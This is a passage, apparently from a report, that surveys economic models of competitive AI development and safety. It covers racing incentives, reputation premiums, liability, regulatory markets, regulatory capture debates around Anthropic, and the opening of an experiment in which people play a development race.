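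Gan then asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. This required reduction is the developer's hurdle, measured in percentage points of hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. For a racing developer, it follows from the costs of the delay:

- Getting its payoff a month later costs the developer 0.25% of its value, because it discounts the future.
- Arriving a month later also reduces its chance of winning the prize by 5% (7.5% × 2/3, since it has two of the three chances still to lose to rivals). The prize makes up half of what it expects to earn, so this costs it 2.5%.
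- The total cost is 2.75%. But when one developer delays, the danger falls by only a third as much as when all three do. A month of delay must therefore be worth at least 3 × 2.75% = 8.25% if everyone took it, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

The hurdle is much lower under a common rule. If all three developers delay by a month, nobody's chance of winning changes and the danger falls by the full amount, so the only loss is the 0.25% from discounting. Of the rest of the 8.3%, 0.50% arises because each developer ignores the protection its delay gives its rivals, and 7.5% comes from the contest.

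| What makes developers hurry | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, ignored harm to rivals and the contest | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Discounting and the contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting and ignored harm to rivals | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting only (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

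A common rule would cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 6%, a drop of 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that drop depends on whether one removes the contest before or after making developers count the harm to their rivals. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the drop. If developers count the harm first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it from 33% to 6%, which is only 39% of the drop. The average of the two shares is 65%.

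The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The contest gives a developer 2.5% for each month it saves, and a developer that counts only a third of the danger treats this as 7.5%. Either force alone supports very little capability research, but the two together support 50%.

Adding competitors strengthens both forces. When the number of developers rises from two to four, the share of computing power each uses for capability research rises from 11% to 95%, the most it can use, and the chance of disaster rises from 53% to 81%. If every developer published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, so some of the competition would remain.

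### One developer's restraint against a common rule

Gan also works out what happens if one developer holds back and the other two respond as suits them best.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Chance of disaster | Chance if all three held back equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, unilateral restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve as a common rule. The rivals slow down slightly because, with one competitor nearly out of the contest, each already has a better chance of winning and so gains less from another month's lead. If the prize were smaller compared with the developers' existing businesses, rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

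In this scenario, Gan's payoff formula also implies that a developer can slow down a good deal on its own and lose little, but that it loses much more if it goes all the way to the safest pace. If it cuts its research share to 10%, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 19%, but its expected payoff falls by at most 3%, because the lower risk of disaster makes up for almost all of the lost prize money. If it cuts the share to 0.06%, the safest pace, its chance of winning falls to about 1% and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth. If all three developers went to that pace together, each would expect more than three times what it gets from racing.

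Even so, a voluntary promise to keep to the common pace wouldn't hold in Gan's model. At that pace, another month of delay removes only 0.25% of the hazard, and a racing developer would speed up unless it removed 8.3%. Fudenberg and Koh find that such promises can hold when developers can respond to a broken promise by racing. Gan's developers can't respond because they choose one research share for the whole period. Real developers can change their plans, but only after they notice what a rival has done, so they fall somewhere between the two models.

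Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still reduce the danger if they led developers to do more safety work. If every developer raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%. Developers would use some of the extra safety to go faster, putting all the remaining 75% into capability research. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

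### How far to trust the numbers

The model's inputs are assumptions about a scenario. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff period and the 75% chance of disaster from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which uses the same scenario, describes these figures as the group's judgments rather than estimates. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for a large part of the 8.3% hurdle mostly because Gan assumes that developers race this fast. The model shows what would explain such a race, but it can't show that real developers are in one.

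The conclusions also weaken when the danger is smaller. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and the contest accounts for an average of 44% of the gap instead of 65%. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of only 5% to 10%. At 10%, a month of delay removes so little danger that developers would go this fast even without a contest, because they discount the future and disregard their rivals' losses. Beliefs about the danger also matter in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A hazard of 0.05 a year, the lowest that supports pacing in the example above, adds up to a 39% chance of disaster over ten years. Developers who think the danger is much lower would prefer to race, even if they are wrong.

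None of these models includes a customer who prefers a careful developer. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, profit depends only on the two developers' technology. In Gan's model of the race, customers receive 45% of the computing power at the start, but what they pay for it doesn't enter the developers' payoffs. Customers have a larger part in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), but only as people who lose services when a regulator makes a single developer spend more on safety. The models therefore can't test whether being trusted is profitable. They show that a developer can have a selfish reason to slow down even when its customers care only about capability.

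## Models in which customers reward safety

A developer can earn back the cost of a constraint if customers can tell which model is safer and will pay more for it. In the second-hand car market described in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), owners know whether their cars are good or "lemons" but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

Suppose that car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. A lower price doesn't help, because the average quality of the cars for sale falls with it. At any price, those cars are worth on average at most 75% of the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold, even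 though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

When buyers can't judge the quality of each seller's product, a seller that improves its own raises their opinion of everything on sale, so its rivals share the benefit while it pays the whole cost. AI developers have this problem whenever customers can't see the results of safety work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but they keep much of this information private. Public tests can also miss faults. In one study, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

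Erlei, Cau and colleagues set up a small market of this kind with 330 participants in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026). Each participant made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and could hand any of them to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Participants who saw only the systems' names picked lemons about as often as if they had chosen at random, and they learned little over the 30 rounds.

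Other participants saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. When six of the ten systems were lemons, a system with the high label had a 67% chance of being good, compared with 40% for one picked at random. Each correct answer earned 30 coins. Over ten decisions, the label increased participants' earnings by 36 coins when three systems were lemons and by 24 when six were. When nine were lemons, three of the four systems with the high label were bad, and the label made no statistically significant difference.

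The label changed which systems people chose but not how often they used AI. Even participants who knew which systems were good handed over only 58% of their decisions to AI. This suggests that a developer with proof of quality will find it easier to take customers from worse rivals than to bring new customers into the market. However, the experiment left out the effect of brands, since the ten systems changed after every decision and none could build a good reputation.

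### Keeping a promise that buyers can't check

Akerlof lists several remedies for hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Licensing only helps if buyers trust whoever grants the licence, a condition studied in some models of AI regulation. A brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by not buying again. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when the threat of losing repeat sales is enough to keep a seller honest.

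Klein and Leffler first assume that if a seller cheats one customer, every customer hears about it before the next purchase. Even then, a seller may cheat, because competition can push the price of a good product down to what it costs to make. An honest seller then makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave. The price has to be far enough above cost that the loss of future sales deters cheating. The amount above cost is the seller's reputation premium. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals.

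Let *P* be the premium a seller earns each year, *S* the money it saves by cheating once, and *r* the rate at which it discounts future income. The seller keeps its promise if

*P*/*r* ≥ *S*.

Suppose a year's access to a model costs $100 to provide with proper safety testing and $60 without it, and the discount rate *r* is 10%. A developer that cheats by skipping the testing saves $40 once but loses its future premiums. If it can charge $104, a premium of $4 every year from next year on is worth $4/0.1 = $40 today, which is just enough to keep it honest. At $102, the future premiums are worth only $20, so cheating is more profitable.

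Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, reaches the same condition and extends it to slow or unlikely discovery. If customers take *n* years to discover the cheating, the premium must be at least *S* × ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1). If they have a probability *z* of discovering it each year, the premium must be at least *rS*/*z*. For the developer in the example, these formulas give:

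| How customers discover the cheating | Premium needed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| For certain, after 1 year | $4 | $104 |
| For certain, after 5 years | $24 | $124 |
| For certain, after 10 years | $64 | $164 |
| 50% chance each year | $8 | $108 |
| 10% chance each year | $40 | $140 |
| 1% chance each year | $400 | $500 |

Customers can buy an untested model for $60, so they will pay $104 only if testing is worth at least $44 to them. If they have a 10% chance of catching a cheat each year, testing has to be worth at least $80 to them, and at 1% it has to be worth at least $440. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may find hard to judge even after buying the product. A safeguard against rare accidents is an extreme case, because a customer may use a model for years without learning whether the safeguard works.

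A developer that expects the market to change suddenly also needs a bigger premium. If there is a 20% chance each year that a leap in capability ends ordinary competition and makes old reputations worthless, the premium needed in the first row of the table rises from $4 to $15. Believing that the race will soon be over can therefore make a developer less honest, even while its customers care about safety.

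In Shapiro's model, the premium only repays the cost of building a reputation. Customers don't trust a new seller, so it has to charge the price of a poor product until it has proved itself. In the example, it would lose $40 in its first year by selling a product for $60 that cost $100 to make. It would then earn $4 a year, and those future earnings together are worth exactly $40. An established developer still has a strong reason to protect its good name, because it loses the whole investment if customers catch it cheating.

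Shapiro also finds that a minimum quality standard lowers the price premium needed to deter cheating. If the law required enough testing to reduce the savings from cheating from $40 to $20, the necessary premium would fall from $4 to $2. Customers who want a safe model would pay less for it, but those who prefer the cheapest, untested model could no longer buy it.

### When a constraint wins customers

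Reputation explains why customers might believe a developer's promise. Whether the promise wins customers also depends on how much capability it costs. The following example uses invented numbers and doesn't come from a published study. Two equally capable developers, A and B, charge the same price and divide the market by a logit rule, the formula that divided the prize in the previous section. A adopts a constraint that costs it *c* units of capability. Customers would value the constraint at *v* units if they fully believed in it, and they believe a fraction *b* of the claim. A's share of the market is then

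$$\text{share}_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(bv - c)}}$$

With *c* at 0.5, the results are:

| Value of the constraint to customers (*v*) | Fraction believed (*b*) | A's market share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 38% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 47.5% |

A gains customers if *bv* > *c*. When the constraint is worth 0.8, A breaks even if customers believe 62.5% of the claim. Proof that persuades doubtful customers can therefore be worth as much to a developer as a safety method that lowers *c*.

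If *bv* is greater than *c*, B has the same reason to adopt the constraint, and once both have adopted it, each has half the market again. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better with the constraint whatever the other does. If *bv* is less than *c*, a developer that adopts the constraint alone still loses customers, but fewer than the capability-only view predicts. At a value of 0.3, it loses 5 percentage points of the market instead of 12.

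A's market share depends on how the value customers put on safety is distributed, as well as on its average. If all customers value the constraint at 0.6, A gets 52.5% of the market. If a fifth of them value it at 3 and the rest don't care, the average is still 0.6, but A's share falls to 48.7%. A customer who cares a lot about safety still counts as only one customer, and A loses some of the others because its model is less capable. A might still make more money by charging a higher price to the customers who care.

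Reputation can also matter when customers don't reward safety. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a market in which customers choose the best-performing model, but a company whose model is too unsafe suffers damage to its reputation. The public and regulators watch an established company more closely than a newcomer, so the established company has to meet a stricter safety limit. Each company divides its training data between examples of the most useful answer and the safest one. Because the established company needs more of the safe examples, its model is less useful than its data would otherwise allow.

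A newcomer can therefore catch up with less data, even if the established company has an unlimited amount. With settings based on language models, when the established company's data grows 16-fold within a certain range, the amount the newcomer needs grows only about 8-fold. Beyond that range, more data doesn't help the established company keep the newcomer out. Jagadeesan and her co-authors derive these results for linear regression, a much simpler method than the one behind language models, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

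Newcomers have an advantage here because few people are watching them, whereas in Shapiro's market they start at a disadvantage because nobody trusts them yet. A large developer is more likely to profit from safety if customers reward a good record than if critics only punish a bad one. When critics only punish, the developer loses less to newcomers if their safety limit is closer to its own, so it has a commercial reason to want a common rule.

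### When the customers are companies

Many of a developer's customers are companies that build their own products on its AI model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses one developer that sells access to several competing firms. These firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots use the AI model to answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays the fine or suffers the bad publicity. In the main version of the paper's economic model, the developer isn't liable for such accidents and its reputation doesn't suffer.

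The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with it, decides how much more safety training to do itself, and competes with the other firms for sales. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

$$\text{cost} = a + \frac{b}{N^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the total amount of effective safety training, $b$ measures how much the firm loses from accidents that training could prevent, and $\beta$ measures how quickly training prevents them. The remaining costs are in $a$. The developer's training helps every firm, but it suits each firm's needs less well than the firm's own.

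Accidents cost the developer nothing directly, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because of how it negotiates fees. Each fee covers the cost of running the model plus a share of what the firm gains by using it. A safer model causes fewer accidents, so the firm gains more and the developer can charge more.

The developer keeps only part of the gain, though. Suppose more safety training would cost it $20 million and save each of ten firms $3 million. If the developer's share of the savings is half, its fees rise by only $15 million, so it doesn't do the training, although the industry would gain $10 million overall. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the developer to do it, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has decided.

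Tsoy gives formulas rather than numerical results, but the formulas show how large the shortfall can be. Suppose the developer's share is half, firms pay a flat subscription, and the developer must do four times as much training to double the training's effect. As long as the firms still do some training of their own, the developer does only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. It does even less if firms pay according to use.

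Competition can push firms to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and also takes sales from its rivals, and this gain in sales benefits the firm but not the industry. With ten firms selling moderately similar products and $\beta$ = 1, each firm aims for twice the amount that would maximise industry profit. That isn't necessarily too much for society, because industry profit leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. But more competitors can also reduce safety, since each firm then has fewer sales to protect.

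The developer's training partly replaces the firms' own. Each firm cuts its training by the same effective amount that the developer provides, so the final product is no safer until the developer's training exceeds the total that the firms want. In the model, a legal minimum never reduces safety, but a very strict one can drive the developer out of the market or persuade firms not to use AI. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees and safety stays the same. New penalties increase safety if training can prevent most of the accidents they punish.

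Tsoy's model leaves out much of the competition between developers. In an extension with several developers, Tsoy matches firms to developers before fees are negotiated, so competing offers reduce the fees but don't change how much developers invest in safety. A developer therefore never wins a customer from a rival by being safer. Safety costs money but doesn't make the AI system less capable, and firms know how safe the system is when they negotiate, so there is no lemons problem. The model does show that a developer can profit from safety even without a reputation to protect, provided that its customers bear the cost of accidents.

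### Safety for people outside the sale

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that companies would often make their products safer even without liability, because sales may fall if products harm consumers. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* agrees that well-informed customers would pay more for products that malfunction less often, but finds that in some cases a company will still disclaim liability in its contracts and invest too little in safety.

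In both arguments, customers have no reason to pay for a safeguard that protects somebody else. In Tsoy's formula, $b$ counts only the customer's own losses. If $b$ is zero, neither the developer nor the firms do any extra safety training, however much outsiders suffer. In the logit example, such a safeguard has a *v* of zero, and a developer that is the only one to adopt it drops to 38% of the market.

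The law can give customers a reason to value other people's safety by making them pay for the harm they do to others. A firm that has to compensate people harmed by its chatbot will want a safer chatbot. But a firm still could not fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe, because the damages would exceed what it could pay. Victims also have to show who was responsible, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns can be difficult because responsibility is divided among developers, the companies that build applications, and users.

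One reply to the objection is that the same techniques can protect both customers and other people. Tsoy mentions training on human feedback, which can teach a model to avoid toxic language, refuse to give unqualified advice and refuse to help with misconduct. A business customer wants the first two for its own benefit, while the third mostly protects other people. A developer that has already hired staff and built tools for the first two can add the third more cheaply.

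The additional work still takes resources even when a technique is shared. Tsoy's extension of the model to several kinds of safety assumes that each kind needs its own investment and that work on one does not improve the others. Some safeguards fit this assumption. For example, developers can filter training data to keep a model from learning about biological threats, but this doesn't benefit an insurance company that uses the model to process claims.

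The other reply is that a company used to looking for faults and delaying products to fix them may also fix faults its customers wouldn't notice. Customers might also take an expensive constraint as a sign of the developer's character. Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. If some managers do, a customer who can't inspect a model could reasonably prefer a developer that has given up revenue to protect strangers. The constraint would then have a positive *v* even though it doesn't protect the customer, but only if a careless developer would find it too expensive to copy.

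Researchers could test the first reply by giving identical copies of a model different amounts of training in buyer safety and measuring harms to outsiders that the training didn't target. If those harms fell, customers who pay for reliability would also be paying for some third-party safety. Habits are harder to test, because cautious founders could make a developer both more reliable and more careful of outsiders. A change in demand, such as large customers starting to insist on reliability, would provide better evidence than a correlation between the two. If the developer then also did more to prevent catastrophic misuse, which those customers hadn't asked for, that would support the idea that one habit leads to the other. To find out whether customers treat a constraint as a sign of character, researchers could check whether customers leave when a developer drops a safeguard that never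 protected them.

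## Models in which regulation changes who gains

A regulator can make a safeguard worthwhile even when customers alone wouldn't pay enough for it, by punishing developers that skip it or helping customers trust those that keep it. Its rules can also cost some developers more than others, which gives companies a reason to lobby for rules that suit them.

### Catching unsafe developers

In the many-round race described earlier, an unsafe developer that the public caught kept its speed and could still win the final prize. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds a regulator that slows a developer caught skipping precautions to half the speed of a safe one. The safe rival then wins two times out of three instead of never.

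Suppose, as before, that the prize is worth 100 per round, that unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, and that skipping precautions carries a 60% chance of disaster. Leaving out the small fee for safety, the average payoffs per round are:

| Developer's choice | Detection rate | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0% | 60 | 30 |
| Safe | 60% | 50 | 40 |
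| Unsafe | 60% | 44 | 19 |

The unsafe developer's expected payoff of 44 has two parts. The developer escapes detection 40% of the time, and racing is then worth 60, which contributes 24. The other 60% of the time it has to slow down but still wins a third of those races, which contributes 20.

Without detection, a developer gets a higher payoff from being unsafe, whatever its rival does. A detection rate of 60% reverses this, making safety the better choice in every case. The payoff changes most for a safe developer with an unsafe rival, rising from 0 to 40. Such a developer no longer needs an agreement with its rival to make safety worthwhile.

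The formulas also show how much detection is enough. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when the chance of disaster is above 33%, but safe play doesn't always spread at that point:

| Detection rate | Safe play spreads if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 30% | 65% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 80% | 0% |

Bova and colleagues conclude that a detection rate of about 60% works best, because developers then take precautions in roughly the cases where precautions raise their joint profits. At 80%, developers take precautions even when the risk is tiny, which the researchers call overregulation. This standard counts only the developers' gains and losses. When the researchers add large harms to outsiders, overregulation is no longer an important concern and higher detection rates become worthwhile.

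Detecting unsafe development costs money, and someone needs a reason to pay for it. Bova and colleagues model a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and every developer must hire a licensed private regulator to check that it meets them. In the model, some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, taking precautions only if they see that their regulator has invested in good testing.

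Suppose good testing costs a regulator 1 more per developer than poor testing, which never catches anybody, and the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe developer caught. Conditionally safe developers behave well when the regulator's tests are good, so a regulator with good tests collects no bounty on them and loses 1 on each. Regulators learn not to invest in good tests, and the developers go back to being unsafe.

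The researchers recommend paying every regulator the 1.2 in advance and taking it back from any that misses an unsafe developer. A regulator with good tests then makes 0.2, and one with poor tests makes nothing. This works only if the government can find out what the regulators missed, so the government still needs its own experts. The scheme also fails with developers that are unsafe whatever the regulator does, because even good regulators then lose the payment too often to cover their costs. In the simulations, regulators sometimes grow complacent when every developer is safe, and unsafe development returns for a while.

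### Giving customers a regulator they can trust

Customers learn nothing from a safety licence if the regulator that grants it is careless. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model this problem as a game in which users decide whether to use an AI system, developers decide whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them.

In their main example, a developer earns 4 when someone uses its system, following the rules costs it 0.5, and a penalty costs it 1.5. A regulator receives 4 in funding when someone uses the system. Enforcing the rules costs it 0.5, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5. If users always use the system, the payoffs are:

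| Developer | Regulator | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | Enforces them | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Follows the rules | Doesn't enforce them | 3.5 | 4 |
| Breaks the rules | Enforces them | 2.5 | 3 |
| Breaks the rules | Doesn't enforce them | 4 | 4 |

A regulator always does better by not enforcing the rules, and without enforcement a developer does better by breaking them. Heavier penalties don't help, because no regulator imposes them. Users then keep using AI if an unsafe system is still better for them than none, and otherwise stop.

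Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers has the same weakness as the bounty in *Both Eyes Open*. Enforcement makes developers follow the rules, which leaves nobody to catch, so regulators stop enforcing and unsafe developers return. In some of the simulations this cycle never ends.

Users can break the cycle if they can tell good regulators from bad ones and avoid systems that a bad one has approved. A regulator that doesn't enforce the rules then loses its funding of 4, while one that enforces them keeps 3.5 if developers follow the rules. Careful developers also gain from a good regulator, because following the rules earns them 3.5 under a regulator that users trust but loses them 0.5 under one that users don't.

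Safe development is stable only if enforcement is cheap enough. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a good regulator loses money even when every user trusts it, and safe development isn't stable. Discerning users can then be worse off than trusting ones, because they turn down systems that would have done them some good. There also have to be enough users and good regulators already. With these numbers, following the rules is worthwhile for a developer only if more than a third of its encounters involve both a willing user and a regulator that enforces the rules. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise capable evaluators and publish information about how reliable they are.

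Users in this model can't choose between rival AI systems, so the model shows when safe development benefits a developer but not whether a careful developer takes customers from a careless one. The market-share example in the previous section suggests that a careful developer could, because a trusted regulator would lead customers to believe more of its claims. But if the regulator certifies both developers, neither takes market share from the other.

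### Changing the prize or the cost of safety

Governments and companies can also change what developers compete for. In 2021, Bova and colleagues modelled the windfall clause, a promise to donate part of any enormous profit. The clause can leave both the leader and its rival better off. Without it, the leader that is 0.3 ahead when enmity is 1 has an AI that works 30% of the time, and its rival's expected payoff is 0. If both promise to donate about 80% of the prize and value the donations 60% as highly as winning, the leader can choose complete safety. Its expected payoff then rises from 0.30 to 0.68, and its rival's rises from 0 to 0.48. Both therefore have a reason to sign, if the promise takes effect only once every competitor has signed. A tax on such profits could have the same effect without anyone having to sign, if developers valued what the government did with the money.

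Governments can also influence safety through the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Suppose quadrupling the computing power spent on either one doubles it. A higher price then makes the race safer if doubling a system's performance cuts its odds of avoiding a disaster by more than half, and more dangerous if it cuts them by less than half. A discount for one developer makes the race safer if it is large enough to put rivals out of contention, because the favoured developer can then win without hurrying. A small discount can make the race more dangerous, even if it goes to a somewhat more cautious developer, because the rival cuts precautions to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results on many numerical cases but did not prove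 them in general. The results still give governments a reason to be wary of modest rewards for the most responsible company.

A rule that requires more safety research doesn't have to slow a developer down if the computing power for it is diverted from serving customers. Gan models one developer during the takeoff period. If its customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received then, and the developer does much of the extra safety work early, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 51%. The developer still reaches every new capability on the original date. It loses revenue but doesn't fall behind its rivals in capability, though the model assumes that lower revenue doesn't reduce the computing power it can buy later.

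### Raising a rival's costs

The same rule can cost one company much more than another. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) argues that a company would rather compete against high-cost rivals than low-cost ones, so it can profit from raising its rivals' costs even if none of them leaves the market. A company that sells below cost to drive out a rival must first lose money, but one that raises its rivals' costs may gain immediately. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) applies the idea to rules that companies lobby for.

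An invented example shows how a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. Developers A and B sell the same service, and each subscription costs $40 to provide. The price is $100 minus $1 for every thousand subscriptions they sell in total. Each developer chooses the most profitable number to sell, given what the other sells. A new law then requires safety testing. A already has a testing department, so the law adds only $3 to its cost per subscription, but B has to build one.

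| Added cost for A | Added cost for B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $60.00 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $3 | $3 | $62.00 | $361,000 | $361,000 |
| $3 | $4.50 | $62.50 | $380,250 | $324,000 |
| $3 | $6 | $63.00 | $400,000 | $289,000 |
| $3 | $12 | $65.00 | $484,000 | $169,000 |

When the law raises B's cost by $4.50, both developers earn less, but A moves ahead of B. A would want the law even then if it cared only about its position relative to B. When B's cost rises by $12, A also earns more than it did before the law, because B sells less and the price goes up. In this example, A's profit rises whenever the law adds more than twice as much to B's costs as to A's.

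### Who benefits from the rules that developers ask for?

Critics suspect Anthropic of doing what the example describes, which they call regulatory capture, where companies bend regulation to their own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By August 2026 he was warning that a federal AI agency would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

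Sacks extended the argument in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down by themselves. He objected to what they wanted in return, including an exemption from antitrust law, which he said they wanted "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would take precedence over product liability. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline developers.

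Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law could be a real obstacle to a joint slowdown. But a company that followed Sacks's advice and slowed down alone could lose ground to its rivals, and liability couldn't cover the largest catastrophes.

Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues that AI needs some regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

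Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in August 2026 that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones. Kahn reports that Amodei pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or low training spending. Kahn accepts that large companies can usually comply more cheaply, but he thinks the public can still be better off. San Francisco, for example, has more than 3,000 restaurants even though chains can follow food-safety rules more easily than small owners can.

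A rule can benefit both the public and the company that asks for it. In the last row of the table, the law costs customers $187,500 through higher prices and lower sales, and costs the two developers a combined $147,000. If it prevents more than $334,500 of harm to other people, it is worth having, even though A gains $84,000. But A would want the law even if it prevented no harm, so A's support isn't evidence for or against it.

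The size of the danger therefore matters more than the company's motives, because a sincere company can still propose a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. Sacks has conceded that Anthropic's motive may be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). But he also called the fears about AI "a panic" in a September 2026 interview, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If he is right, strict rules would prevent little harm, and their main effect might be to protect established companies.

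The details of a rule give evidence of its purpose. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a model that failed. These dangers mostly affect people other than the developer and its customers, and the rule could block products from Amodei's company, Anthropic. Both features fit a rule meant to protect the public.

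The threshold is weaker evidence. It exempts start-ups, but a rule can still favour the best-prepared of the few companies above it, as A and B show. The rule would also cover more companies over time if computing power became cheaper and the government didn't raise the threshold.

Who gains would depend largely on what counts as passing. A rule that sets a required result lets rivals find a cheaper way to reach it, while one that copies Anthropic's existing procedures would cost Anthropic little and everyone else more. The power to reverse a release creates a similar problem for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that sells access through its own computers can withdraw a model, but nobody can recall every downloaded copy. A strict rule might be justified because open-weight models are harder to control in an emergency, but it would also burden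 a group of Anthropic's competitors. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models.

The choice of testers matters too. Sacks questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh suggest could monitor developers' progress. Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more to private regulators that they think will judge them favourably. If the government assigned the testers and checked their work, a developer would be less able to pay for a favourable verdict.

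Exemptions from other laws deserve particular suspicion. If regulatory approval shielded a developer from lawsuits, the developer would gain from approval even when the tests were useless. An antitrust exemption limited to safety measures and the pace of development would give companies less room to act as a cartel than one that let them discuss prices or customers.

The clearest evidence of a company's motive for supporting a rule would come if the rule turned out to hurt that company more than its rivals, for example by blocking its newest model while a competitor's stayed on sale. A company that wanted only to raise its rivals' costs would then have no reason to keep supporting the rule.

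## Experiments in which people and AI models play a development race

The models so far assume that developers choose, or gradually copy, the strategy with the highest payoff. In 2026, two research teams published experiments testing how people and AI models behave in such a race.

### The rules

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the many-round race from *To regulate or not* into a short online game. They recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. Each participant ran a company that competed with one other. In every round, both companies chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices and who was ahead. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races should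 last nine rounds on average.

The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 points each. Companies also earned points every round, 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it got 2.4 points and the safe one got 0.6.

If an unsafe company won or tied, a setback could wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of the company's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a company that was unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% risk.

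If both companies never change their behaviour, they earn these amounts on average:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe company against a safe one | Safe company against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
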